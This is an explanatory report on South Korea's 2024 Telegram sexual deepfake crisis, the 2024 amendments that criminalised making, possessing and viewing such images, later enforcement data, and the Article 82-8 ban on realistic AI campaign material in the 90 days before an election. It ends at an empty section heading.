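# South Korea's 2024 deepfake sexual abuse crisis and its election deepfake rules

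## What happened in South Korea's deepfake sexual abuse crisis of 2024?

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to look or sound real. A sexual deepfake puts a real person's face or body into sexual content without their consent. In August 2024 South Koreans learned that users of the messaging app Telegram were sharing sexual deepfakes of students, teachers and other women they knew, often in chat rooms for a single school or university. The following month parliament made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. A separate law, passed in December 2023, bans realistic AI-made campaign material in the 90 days before an election.

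### The Nth Room case and the law before September 2024

Telegram had already been used for sexual abuse in South Korea in the Nth Room case, which ran from 2018 to 2020. Chat room operators blackmailed women and girls into filming sexual images of themselves. Cho Ju-bin, who led one of the rings, received a 42-year sentence, according to DW's *South Korea* (2024). Police asked Telegram for help seven times during the investigation and the company ignored every request, according to The Star's *Inside the deepfake porn crisis engulfing Korean schools* (2024), which carried a BBC report. The authorities took no action against the platform because they feared accusations of censorship.

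In March 2020 parliament also created the first offence aimed at sexual deepfakes, by adding an article to the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes (the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act). The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $37,500. But prosecutors had to show that the maker intended to distribute the material. Someone who made a sexual deepfake of an adult solely for private use committed no offence under this article, and neither did anyone who only downloaded or watched one. Minors had more protection, because people who made such images of them could face charges of producing child sexual exploitation material under the Act on the Protection of Children and Youth against Sex Offenses (the Youth Protection Act).

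*경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for a women's policy foundation in Gyeonggi Province, summarises a study of 124 first-instance judgments under the 2020 article. Judges read the article's intent requirement strictly, and proof of intent often decided whether they convicted. They suspended the sentences of 48.8% of the defendants and sent 22% to prison. Many cases never reached court. In 2023 police suspended 38.2% of their investigations under the article, compared with about 10.9% for digital sex crimes as a whole. Before 2024 most of the known victims were K-pop singers and other celebrities, which 백 and 박 give as one reason the public paid little attention.

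### From two universities to the whole country

The first case to change this came from Seoul National University, the country's most prestigious university. In 2021 a student whom CNN calls by the pseudonym Ruma received pictures of her own face on naked bodies, along with screenshots of a Telegram room where dozens of people were commenting on them. Police had already dropped other students' complaints after a few months, saying they could not identify suspects. Ruma and other victims turned to Won Eun-ji, an activist who had helped expose the Nth Room case. Won posed as a man in his thirties, spent nearly two years gaining the trust of people in the room, and helped police set up a sting. Police arrested two former students of the university in May 2024 and eventually identified at least 61 victims. The main perpetrator was sentenced to nine years in prison.

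The Inha University case followed in August. *Police probe Telegram chat room sharing explicit photos of Inha University students* reported that the chat room had been active since 2020 and had around 1,200 participants, who shared victims' phone numbers and addresses along with the images. Police had identified four victims by then, while press reports put the number of targeted students at 20 or 30. According to Asia Economy's *1,000 University Students Shared 'Deepfake Videos' in Chat Room for 4 Years*, participants held votes to choose the next victim. One woman had gone to the police in 2023, and in March 2024 they arrested a man who had redistributed the material, but the room's operator was still at large when the story broke.

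Ko Narin, a reporter at the newspaper Hankyoreh, suspected there were more such rooms. She searched social media and found dozens, including rooms for individual high schools and middle schools. Her report turned two university scandals into a national one within days. On 24 August an anonymous post on X announced "another Nth Room" case, and it had more than 18 million views by 4 September, according to *Deepfake deluge enrages South Korea* (Perryer, 2024).

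Lists of schools began to spread at the same time. Asia Economy's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools... Deepfake 'Gyeopjijinbang' Shock Spreads* reported that by 26 August one account on X had named 222 schools, 160 of them high schools. A teenage boy then put the reports on an online map. He had heard that there were about five victims at his own school, and he knew one of them. He built the site in two hours and modelled it on maps of COVID-19 infections. The Korea Times' *Deepfake map made by middle school student goes viral nationwide* (2024) reported that the map showed more than 500 schools and received over 3 million visits within a few days. The boy worked from hundreds of emails and social media messages, which he said he could not confirm.

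Women and girls across the country took down their photos. On 27 August President Yoon Suk Yeol told his cabinet that "anyone can be a victim" and ordered a thorough investigation (Lee, 2024, *President Yoon vows crackdown on deepfake porn as digital sex crime surges*). The National Police Agency announced a seven-month crackdown the same day. The Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), the regulator that reviewed illegal online content, said it would double its monitoring staff and seek a direct line to Telegram.

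Many protesters thought this was late and did not address the real problem. Nearly 70 students and members of women's groups gathered at Gangnam Station in Seoul on 29 August, and larger rallies followed. At a rally on 6 September, Kim Yeo-jin, who heads a support organisation for victims of online sexual violence, went through the past decade's scandals and the laws that had followed each of them, and asked why the same thing kept happening. She answered that officials had not addressed misogyny and structural discrimination against women, in a speech collected in YWCA's *텔레그램 딥페이크 성폭력 대응 긴급집회 발언문 모음* (2024). She was also criticising Yoon, who had said that structural sexism no longer existed in South Korea and whose government had left the post of gender equality minister vacant since February (Gong, *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*, 2024).

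On 2 September the police said that they had opened an investigation into Telegram on suspicion of aiding and abetting the spread of sexual deepfakes. They said South Korean law enforcement had never investigated the company before. Within two days the KCSC passed on an apology in which Telegram called the situation "unfortunate" and regretted "miscommunication". The company had also removed 25 videos that the regulator had listed. It probably helped that French authorities had arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August. The response was a small change from Telegram's silence in the Nth Room case, given that the KCSC had received nearly 6,500 requests to deal with sexual deepfakes, on Telegram and elsewhere, in the first seven months of 2024. By the end of September Telegram had agreed to a hotline and removed 148 videos of digital sex crimes.

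### How the rooms worked

Users called the rooms "mutual acquaintance rooms" or "humiliation rooms". Journalists at Asia Economy counted 8,397 members in ten regional rooms. Adding a nationwide room and the university rooms brought the total to about 20,000. These totals will count some people more than once. Dozens of smaller rooms were for particular districts and schools. Ko told the BBC that one group for underage pupils at one school had more than 2,000 members. If members produced a lot of material about one girl, she might get her own room.

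The rooms were organised to bring together members who knew the same women. A member would post a woman's personal details in the room for his region and wait for someone else who knew her, and the two could then exchange photos and fake images of her. Many rooms also had entry conditions. To join one, each new member had to provide more than four photos of someone, with her name, age and the area where she lived, so nobody could join just to watch.

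Money also played some part. Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security, said in *Generative AI drives surge in deepfake porn* that Telegram pays half its advertising revenue to owners of channels with more than 1,000 subscribers. But most accounts of the school and university rooms describe a social activity rather than a business. In one university case from April 2025, police caught 15 people over a room that targeted 17 alumnae. The man who ran it was a graduate student, reportedly from the same university, according to Asia Economy's *15 Arrested for Distributing Synthetic Nude Photos of University Alumni*.

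Much of the harm came from the abuser being someone the victim knew. Chang Dahye, a researcher at the Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice who has studied online sexual assault, told Gong that women in this situation lose trust in the people around them and fear that they can no longer live their everyday lives among them. A victim often cannot tell which classmate or colleague is responsible. The personal details in the rooms made the harm worse, because anonymous members could contact the women directly to taunt or threaten them.

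Even unrealistic images seem to have caused serious harm. *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, includes the account of a Seoul National University graduate who described the images of her as very crude. She still developed panic disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder and lost a year of her doctoral studies. She was shocked that dozens of people, some of whom she probably knew, had joined in. But a student told the BBC that police had advised a victim at her university not to pursue her case, partly because "the photos were fake".

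### Victims and suspects in 2024

Several agencies published figures during the crisis, but they counted different things. A state centre for victims of digital sex crimes counted the people who came to it. The Korea Times' *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* (2024) gives its total up to late August. The education ministry counted reports from schools, and police counted suspects. The latest police figure below comes from ABC News' *South Korea fights deepfake porn with tougher punishment and regulation*, published on 6 November.

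| Period in 2024 | Number | Who it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 25 August | 781 | People who asked the state centre for help over sexual deepfakes; 288 (36.9%) were minors | The Korea Times |
| Whole year | 1,807 | People the centre helped; 839 (46.4%) were teenagers or younger, and 97% were female | 백 and 박 |
| 1 January to 6 September | 617 | Victims in schools: 588 students, 27 teachers and 2 other staff | 백 and 박 |
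| January to early November | More than 900 | Students, teachers and staff who reported to the ministry; universities not included | CNN |
| January to July | 178 | Police suspects; 131 (73.6%) were minors | Lee |
| To early October | 387 | Police suspects; more than 80% were teenagers | ABC News |
| To early November | 506 | Police suspects; 411 (81%) were aged 10 to 19 | ABC News |

If the state centre's two totals are comparable, more than a thousand of the year's 1,807 victims came forward after 25 August. Publicity must explain some of that increase. Women who had never heard of the rooms searched for images of themselves, and others reported abuse from years before. But the number of victims who were minors was already rising before the publicity, from 53 recorded by police in 2021 to 181 in 2023.

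The Associated Press wrote that police had "detained" the 387 and later 506 suspects, but police probably identified and booked most of them without holding them in custody. CNN, citing a police statement, reported 964 cases from January to October and only 23 arrests.

### Was the scale exaggerated?

None of these figures depends on the school lists, which nobody formally verified. On 27 August, as the map approached 500 schools, the education ministry had reports of 196 victims and had passed most of the cases to the police. A school could be listed because someone had mentioned it in a chat room, even if no image of a pupil had been found. The circulating screenshots were also hard to check, because many did not show the room's name, the people who posted them were anonymous, and the rooms were often closed to outsiders or had already shut down. Raphael Rashid, a freelance journalist in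 Seoul, told Perryer that he believed people were being victimised in many rooms, but that "we don't know how many".

A survey by the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union received 2,492 reports in two days and counted 517 people as direct or indirect victims. Only 29 of them had confirmed for themselves that someone had made fake images from their photos, according to Asia Economy's *Jeon-gyo-jo, 517 Victims of 'School Deepfake'... Relevant Ministries Take Emergency Measures*. The other 488 had heard about images or received threats. Some of the threats that frightened pupils may have been empty, as the union found that people were using the leaked lists to demand money and photos from pupils at the schools named.

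The public argument was mostly about the size of a Telegram channel where users could submit photos of women they knew and get sexual images back within seconds. Hankyoreh had reported that it had around 227,000 participants. On 28 August Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from the small Reform New Party, told a parliamentary committee that the threat was being "overestimated". He said that foreign developers had built the channel and that the figure of 220,000 covered users worldwide. He also worried about excessive regulation and about schoolboys being investigated over a single remark. Park Ji-hyun, a former opposition leader who had helped expose the Nth Room case, replied that a politician with basic common sense would not bring up overregulation before preventing further victims. She asked how else anyone could identify perpetrators if temporarily blocking Telegram went too far and the company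 would not cooperate. Asia Economy's *Lee Jun-seok "Deepfake Sexual Crimes Not That Serious... Worried About Overregulation"* reported both sides. YouTube suspended advertising payments to a YouTuber known as Ppeokka, who had also called the alarm an overreaction.

Lee was right about the number, because a channel's subscriber count does not show where its users live, let alone how many of them made images of Korean women. But the number's weakness was poor support for his wider claim, because the confirmed cases did not depend on it. Those cases probably undercount the abuse, since many victims never learn that images of them exist, and police were solving only about half of the cases that reached them.

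Similar caution applies to the claim that South Korea is the country most targeted by deepfake pornography. It comes from a 2023 study of ten pornographic websites and 85 channels on YouTube and Dailymotion by Security Hero, an American cybersecurity firm. *Gov't, public and parents on alert as deepfake sex crimes rise* reports that 53% of the people shown in the material were Korean, mostly singers and actresses. The firm did not examine Telegram, so its estimate is very weak evidence of how common the abuse was in schools.

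## What did the sexual deepfake laws of late 2024 change, and have they worked?

The National Assembly passed the main amendment to the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act on 26 September 2024, about a month after the school chat rooms became national news. Of the 249 members present, 241 voted for it and eight abstained, according to Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*. The cabinet approved it on 10 October, and it took effect on 16 October, the day the government promulgated it.

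| Conduct | Before 16 October 2024 | Since 16 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual deepfake in order to distribute it | Up to five years in prison | Up to seven years in prison |
| Making one for private use | No offence under this Act | Up to seven years in prison |
| Distributing one | Up to five years in prison | Up to seven years in prison |
| Possessing, buying, saving or watching one | No offence under this Act | Prison for up to three years, or a fine of at most 30 million won |

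The new maximum for makers applies whether or not they meant to distribute the image, as Outlook India's *South Korea To Criminalise Watching Or Possessing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* reported. This is probably a bigger change than the two extra years, because prosecutors no longer have to prove what a defendant planned to do with a file. The possession offence also gives them a simple charge against customers. Its fine was worth $22,251 at the time, according to The Korea Times' *Cabinet passes new bill to criminalize even possession of deepfake porn* (2024). 조혜민's study of 152 first-instance judgments, which 백 and 박 summarise, found that 22.6% of offenders had asked someone else on Telegram or social media to make the image.

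The possession offence covers images, video and audio that someone has edited or composited from recordings of a real person's face, body or voice, against that person's will and in a form that could cause sexual desire or shame. It also covers copies, and material that the person agreed to at first but did not agree to have distributed. 백 and 박 point out that the Act may not cover a sexual image of a recognisable person generated without any recording of her. They add that it does not cover a post that puts a woman's ordinary photo beside a sex video of somebody else, so that viewers take her for the woman in the video. They also summarise an article by 정경환, who worries that the elements of the offence are too vague and could restrict legitimate expression.

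### Does a viewer have to know what the image is?

News reports disagreed from the first day about whether the offence of possessing or viewing deepfakes required knowledge. Daum News' *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024) said it applied to people who did so "knowingly", while Asia Business Daily reported that people could be punished even if they did not know.

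The confusion came from a late change to the bill. The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment* (2024) reported that the version approved by the legislation and judiciary committee on 25 September included the word "knowingly". Some people feared that without it the law could punish someone who saved a file without realising what it was. Others argued that the word would clash with the existing legal system and its terminology. The opposition then proposed deleting it, and the Assembly accepted the amendment before the final vote.

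The final text therefore omits the word "knowingly", but Korean criminal law generally punishes only people who are aware of the facts that make their act a crime. The Supreme Court applied this principle to sexual deepfakes on 30 April 2026, in ruling 2026Do541, holding that the possession offence begins when a person starts to hold a file knowing what it is. The case did not concern watching, but judges seem unlikely to treat a viewer more harshly than someone who keeps the file. The older offence of possessing illegally filmed sexual images has the same maximum penalties and also omits "knowingly", which may be the clash that opponents of the word had in mind.

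In the same ruling, the Supreme Court held that people can be punished for keeping sexual deepfakes they saved before the law took effect on 16 October 2024. The defendant had saved 195 of them in 2019 and 2020, including one of a fellow university student, and still had them when police seized the defendant's devices on 16 December 2024. The Gwangju High Court had acquitted the defendant of possessing them because prosecutors had not proved any new act to keep control of the files after the law took effect. The Supreme Court sent the case back because possession continues for as long as someone keeps control of a file. Courts can therefore punish possession during the two months after the law took effect, but not during the years before. In practice, anyone who knowingly held such files on 16 October 2024 had to delete them.

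Watching without saving is harder to prove. Evidence may include temporary copies that a messaging app stored automatically on a phone, or a viewer's comments on an image or payment to see it. An undercover officer in a chat room can record who was there and what they wrote. Membership alone would be weak evidence, since a member may never have opened a particular file. Knowledge should be easier to prove in rooms where people had to hand over a woman's photos and personal details to join.

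### When the victim is a minor

The Youth Protection Act is much harsher. Making child sexual exploitation material carries five years to life in prison. Distributing it carries at least three years, or five if done for profit. Buying, possessing or watching it carries at least one year, with no option of a fine. A parliamentary committee approved tougher provisions on 23 September 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill strengthening punishment for deepfake sex crimes against teens* (2024). The amended Act, also dated 16 October, created a separate offence of threatening a minor with such material, with a minimum sentence of three years, or five if the offender uses the threat to force the victim to do something.

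But this Act does not automatically cover a sexual deepfake of a real child. In ruling 2024Do17801 of 14 August 2025, the Supreme Court considered two images made from photos of the same minor. The defendant had put her face on an unknown woman's body in one and combined her photo with a man's genitals in the other. Prosecutors wanted a conviction for producing child sexual exploitation material.

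The Act defines this material as showing either an actual child, or a person or representation "clearly recognisable" as a child, in a sexual act. The court held that a deepfake can never meet the first definition, because it shows an image its maker created, not the child herself. A deepfake can meet the second if it depicts the child in a sexual act. Judges must then consider everything about the image together, including how old the person looks, the victim's real age and identity, how the image was made and its setting.

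The court upheld the acquittal on the heavier charge and left the conviction under the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act in place. It gave little explanation of why neither image met the second definition. Prosecutors can still use the Youth Protection Act against people who make deepfakes of minors, but proving that the victim is a real minor is not enough. The minimum sentence for makers under that Act was as long as the maximum for this defendant's offense under the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act.

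### Undercover police and faster removal

Police had been able to investigate undercover since September 2021, but only in cases with minors as victims. On 14 November 2024 parliament extended this to adult victims, by 272 votes out of the 273 members present. Prosecutors must request such an operation and a court must approve it, according to The Star's *When adults too need protection* (2024). The October amendments to the Youth Protection Act had already allowed police to get approval afterwards for some investigations in which officers conceal who they are. They also obliged police to ask the KCSC to remove child sexual exploitation material that they find. (The regulator has since taken a new Korean name, 방송미디어통신심의위원회, but English-language newspapers were still calling it the KCSC in October 2026.)

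A third law, on preventing sexual violence and protecting its victims, made local as well as national government responsible for helping victims get images removed. It extended this help to personal details posted with the images, and gave the support centres a firm legal basis. The main one, the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response, opened in 2018 and now has 17 regional hubs. In 2025 it removed 318,000 videos and photos for 10,600 people, according to *South Korea's women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. That figure includes hidden-camera footage and intimate images shared without consent as well as deepfakes. One victim, a member of the military, told AFP that the centre's specialists could not reach the encrypted apps where people had shared deepfakes of her, but that its support had still made "a huge difference".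 The centre had helped her pay for a trauma diagnosis to use as evidence in court.

### What police have done since August 2024

Police had a poor record before the crackdown. In 2023 they sent only 71 of 144 sexual deepfake cases to prosecutors and detained suspects in two, according to figures in Minji Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*. Most suspended cases had stalled because police could not identify or find a suspect. The crackdown ran from 28 August 2024 to March 2025. Police received 367 reports in its first month, compared with 180 in all of 2023.

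The most recent national figures come from a second crackdown, in 2025. A police officer presented them at an Amnesty International forum in August 2026, as Jung Min-ho (2026) reported in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*. Police recorded 1,553 deepfake offences, the largest category and 35.2% of all cybersex crimes they detected. They apprehended 3,557 people for cybersex crimes of every kind, 1,761 of them teenagers. The article gives the teenage share as 47.6%, but these numbers make it 49.5%. Police may have calculated the lower percentage from a different count, since it would fit a total of about 3,700 people. In deepfake cases alone, more than 90% of suspects were in their teens or twenties.

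These figures combine possession and viewing with making and distribution, so they cannot show how often police have pursued people only for watching or keeping an image, which the 2024 amendment made a crime. Defendants in the known cases tend to face several charges at once. The defendant in ruling 2026Do541, for example, was also on trial for distributing sexual material for profit.

The arrest of a Seoul police officer on 16 September 2026 shows how the new powers can be used together. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung Da-hyun, 2026) reports that police in Busan got court approval in December 2025 to go undercover in a Telegram room where members were allegedly sharing sexual deepfakes. An investigator watched the room for several months before identifying the officer as a suspected distributor. When police seized his phone in August, their warrant mentioned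 three deepfakes, but forensic analysis found about 5,600 images and videos, including some 2,600 deepfakes and 1,600 pieces of child sexual abuse material.

Police allege that he used AI apps to make more than 400 of the deepfakes, of people he knew, between March 2022 and July 2026. He has reportedly confessed. If the allegations are true, he began two years before he joined the force and carried on for 21 months after possession became a crime. Investigators had come across him before over a similar offence, but he reportedly received a suspended indictment, which means that prosecutors chose not to take him to court. Under the 2024 law, prosecutors can charge him over every sexual deepfake he knowingly kept, without showing that he meant to distribute it. But police still took nine months to get from the undercover warrant to an arrest.

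### What foreign platforms will not do

Investigations like this are slow partly because police depend on companies abroad. According to Jung Min-ho, police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 responses, or 58%. That rate may overstate how much the companies helped, because a response need not contain anything that identifies a suspect.

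Removing the content is even harder. Kim Byung-joon, who leads a KCSC team that works to stop illegal content spreading, told the forum that overseas sites rarely comply with its requests and that it has no practical way to force them to. When they don't comply, the KCSC asks South Korean internet providers to block access, but the original stays online, and people can still reach it through foreign servers and copy it again.

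Police want liaison offices in the countries where the big platforms are based, and they want South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime. In 2023, the Council of Europe invited the country to join. According to 백 and 박, 81 states had ratified the convention by November 2025, and its members are to help each other secure electronic evidence. Joining would help police more than it would help the KCSC, and only where a platform's home country is a member and the platform has kept the data.

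On 20 August 2026, parliament passed a law that lets prosecutors ask a court to confiscate the proceeds of digital sex crimes without a conviction when the offender has fled abroad or can't be identified, the Ministry of Justice announced. This could hurt people who run chat rooms for money, but it will do nothing about classmates who trade images for amusement.

### Is there more abuse, or do police find more of it?

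Case numbers may rise because there is more abuse, but also because victims report more of it or police look harder for it. A new offence also adds cases that nobody would have counted before.

Increased reporting and policing best explain the jump in late 2024. Police had received 812 reports that year by the end of the crackdown's first month, about 445 of them in the eight months before it began, so the monthly rate had risen more than sixfold. The new offences cannot explain this rise because they took effect only in mid-October, and abuse itself is very unlikely to have multiplied by six in the same weeks that the scandal filled the news. The police total for 2025 is harder to interpret because it includes the new offences and comes from another crackdown.

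The KCSC's figures avoid one of these problems because they count pieces of content, not suspects. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports how many sexual deepfake videos went to the regulator for review.

| Period | Videos |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 15,808 |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 |

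The KCSC has probably dealt with most of the 2026 videos that the newspaper describes as "pending review", because 백 and 박 give almost identical numbers up to 2024 for the KCSC's requests for removal or blocking.

The fall of almost a third in 2025, the first full year of the new law, could mean that the law deterred people or that the public lost interest. 백 and 박 write that the issue lost public attention after the declaration of martial law in December 2024, the president's impeachment and the change of government. The rise in 2026 makes a lasting deterrent effect less likely. If the rate of the first eight months continues, the year will end with about 26,000 videos, more than in 2024.

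Some of the 2026 rise probably reflects more abuse. Convincing fakes have become easier to make, and a deletion specialist at the national centre told AFP, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that since 2025 she and her colleagues have seen more deepfakes of ordinary women and girls, with younger victims. However, one image can produce many cases as people repost it, and better monitoring tools find more copies. A regular survey asking people whether anyone has made such images of them would be better evidence than any of these counts, though it would miss victims who do not know. Police reports also miss children who decide not to file a complaint. Minji Kim describes minors who went to the police but gave up when they learned that investigators would notify their parents.

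### Punishment, education or pressure on platforms

The argument for punishment is that the rooms depended on impunity. According to 백 and 박, offenders were confident that nobody would catch them and that the penalty would be light if anyone did. They had reason to expect a light penalty, since 47.2% of offenders in the study of 152 judgments, decided under the old law, received suspended sentences. The rooms also need an audience, and the possession offence puts members who never post at risk of punishment for the first time. But a higher maximum sentence does little if police cannot identify the offender, so the undercover powers may matter more than the longer sentences.

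Punishment can do less when suspects are teenagers. Many suspects go through the juvenile justice system, and children under 14 face no criminal penalty. Cho Seung-no, a Seoul cybercrime investigator, told the Amnesty forum that many young suspects had treated the images as entertainment to share with friends and said they had not realised it was a serious offence. Speakers at the forum called for better teaching about digital citizenship and the harm sexual deepfakes cause.

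백 and 박 also favour education, but they disagree with this diagnosis. They cite an education ministry survey from late 2024 in which pupils already knew that such images are a crime and understood how much victims suffer, so they expect lessons that repeat this to achieve little. They would rather address pupils as bystanders, who can refuse to pass an image on, blame the victim or spread rumours about her. Both accounts may be right, since a boy can know that something is wrong without believing that the police will come after him for it. In the survey, 85.5% of pupils wanted education and awareness work, and 79.8% wanted quick and certain punishment.

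Kim Yeo-jin, the campaigner who spoke at the September 2024 rally, still held the same view in 2026. She told AFP that removing images would never be enough without more gender equality and better teaching about it in schools, The Straits Times reported. Clare McGlynn, a British law professor who studies image-based sexual abuse, was more positive, calling South Korea's support for victims an example to the rest of the world. They are judging different things, since the country is unusually good at helping women after the images appear, but there is little evidence so far that it has reduced the number who need help.

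In theory, duties on platforms would act earlier. The United States' Take It Down Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours of a valid request, and 백 and 박 put the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is not a substitute, because its labelling duty applies to companies that provide AI services and not to someone who uses one to make a fake of a classmate. A label would not make the image less abusive either. Fines are at most 30 million won and begin only after a grace period of at least a year, according to The Korea Times' *Can Korea's AI law stop deepfake crimes*.

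Even a strong duty to remove content works best on public websites, where a victim or a regulator can find an image and report it. The European Union's Digital Services Act does not cover private chats on Telegram, as 백 and 박 note. Many of the school chat rooms were closed groups whose members did not want to report anything, so a platform that waits for complaints would have learned of them only after someone leaked a screenshot or a police officer got in.

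## What does the election law forbid, and is the ban too broad?

South Korea's parliament passed the election deepfake rules eight months before the school chat rooms became national news, so the rules were not a response to the sexual abuse crisis. Lawmakers were thinking of candidates who campaigned with AI copies of themselves, and of fakes that might mislead voters shortly before an election.

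### From "AI Yoon" to the 90-day ban

In the 2022 presidential election, the eventual winner, Yoon Suk Yeol, used an AI-made likeness called "AI Yoon" to promote a friendlier image of himself, according to Asia Business Daily's *Election Year, Deepfake Targeting Swing Voters*. At the time, the National Election Commission (NEC), which runs South Korean elections and interprets election law, let campaigners use deepfakes if they labeled them as such and kept them free of falsehood and defamation, 김명훈 reported in the legal newspaper 한국법률일보.

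In November 2023 a parliamentary subcommittee split over whether the law should block AI campaigning at all and how it should punish falsehoods, and there was talk of dropping the bill. On 4 December the members unanimously agreed to a compromise that allowed campaigners to use labelled deepfakes except in the 90 days before an election. Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* reported that the chairman, Kim Young-bae, said the ban would bind candidates themselves. He cited California and Texas, which have bans of 60 and 30 days, as models. Korea's 90 days matches an existing deadline, after which members of parliament may not hold meetings to report to voters on their work. The period does not seem to be based on any finding about how long a fake takes to correct.

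The full committee approved the bill the next day, and Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned* used Yoon's avatar as the example of what would become illegal. The National Assembly passed the bill on 20 December. The law took effect on 29 January 2024, so the ban did not cover the first 18 days of the 90-day period before the general election of 10 April.

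### What the law says

Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act bans the use of AI-made sounds, images or videos that are hard to tell from reality for election campaigning. The ban runs from the 90th day before an election to election day, and covers making, editing, distributing, screening and posting such material for that purpose. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*.

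At all other times, anyone who campaigns with such material must label it so that people can clearly see that it is virtual and AI-made. The fine for omitting the label is up to 10 million won. The first fines under Article 82-8 were 5 million won each, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025).

Article 250 of the same Act, an older provision, bans publishing false statements to get a candidate elected or defeated. It applies in both periods and to any medium. A label is no defence if the content is false, and the penalty is heavier if a campaigner spreads a false deepfake without the required label. In the last 90 days, a realistic deepfake with false content can therefore violate both the deepfake ban and Article 250.

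The NEC and candidates can also ask whoever posted unlawful material, or the website hosting it, to delete it. Anyone who receives such a request from the NEC must comply without delay and has three days to object. Most voters who break the rules are more likely to have a post deleted than to go to prison.

### How the NEC reads the ban

The fullest guidance is in the NEC's casebook for the June 2026 local elections, *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), which warns that court rulings may change parts of it.

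Campaigning means acting to get someone elected or defeated, not just giving an opinion about an election or carrying out a party's ordinary activities. In a 2016 ruling quoted in the casebook, the Supreme Court held that judges should look at a person's outward conduct as a voter would see it. The closer election day is, the more easily judges can infer a campaign purpose without an explicit appeal for votes. 김명훈 reported two examples of illegal posts that the NEC gave before the 2025 presidential election. Neither example depends on the content being false. In one, a supporter posts a fake voice recording or image of a preliminary candidate with words of endorsement. In the other, an opponent posts a deepfake to draw attention to an issue involving a candidate and adds that the candidate should lose.

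The NEC interprets "hard to tell from reality" broadly. At a meeting with internet companies in April 2025, it said voters must be able to tell intuitively, using common sense, that content is fake, and that content breaks the law if there is even a slight possibility of mistaking it for real, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. According to the casebook, a fake can meet this test even if someone could spot it by studying it closely or by knowing about deepfakes.

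It also gives answers for more ordinary material:

| Material in the last 90 days | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| AI-written text, or a screenshot of it | No |
| A photo that someone retouched by hand in ordinary Photoshop | No |
| A realistic image made with a program's AI functions | Possibly |
| A lawmaker's own deepfake report on work in parliament | No, unless it amounts to campaigning |
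| A deepfake about that lawmaker's work from a third party | Yes |
| A deepfake appeal to vote that favours no party or candidate | Generally no |
| Party primary campaigning by the methods the Act lists | No |
| A realistic campaign deepfake that someone posted earlier and left online | Yes; it has to come down before the period starts |

A candidate can still have AI write a speech or a leaflet. The interior minister therefore overstated the ban in April 2026 when he said, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the Election, Fake News Using AI Will Be Severely Punished* (2026), that election campaigns using AI are illegal whether labelled or not.

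The ban's starting date can also cause trouble. Several neighbouring articles have a special starting point for by-elections, but Article 82-8 does not. Read literally, it started the ban for the presidential election of 3 June 2025 on 5 March, a month before Yoon's removal from office made that election necessary. It would be hard to prove that someone was campaigning during that month, because the election had not yet been called.

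### Avatars, cartoons, parodies and shared clips

A candidate may use a realistic, labeled avatar of themselves 91 days before the election, but using it the next day is a crime, even with the candidate's consent.

Cartoons are usually safe because voters would not mistake them for real footage. The NEC's 2025 warning mentioned the trend for profile pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, but only to show how easily people can now make AI images. A drawn character that speaks in a candidate's voice is riskier. According to the casebook, the ban can apply even when the voice is genuine if the words, setting and character's appearance together could make viewers think the situation was real.

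The Act has no exception for satire. A parody is legal if voters can immediately recognize it as parody, or if it comments on a politician without trying to affect the result. But many parodies work by looking real for the first few seconds, and these are likely to fail the NEC's test. The maker would also find it harder to deny a campaign purpose if the parody appeared in the final week before the election.

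The ban applies whether or not the content is true, so an AI re-creation of a real event can also be illegal. Suppose a candidate held a well-documented meeting that nobody filmed. A realistic AI version of it would break Article 82-8. A supporter could describe the meeting in writing, draw it or film actors re-enacting it without breaking that article, although the Act's other campaign rules would still apply.

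The ban covers distributing and posting, so people who share someone else's clip may also be breaking the law. They should have a defence if they honestly believed the footage was real, just as people who unknowingly keep a sexual deepfake do, but not if they knew it was AI-made and shared it to help a candidate.

Outside the 90-day ban period, the election law's labelling rule also applies to people who share deepfakes, unlike the labelling duty in the AI Basic Act. In July 2026, President Lee Jae-myung asked officials about someone who reuses only the unlabelled parts of a labelled video, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Ministry Work Reports*. If that person used a realistic deepfake to campaign, Article 82-8 would require a new label.

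### The case against the ban

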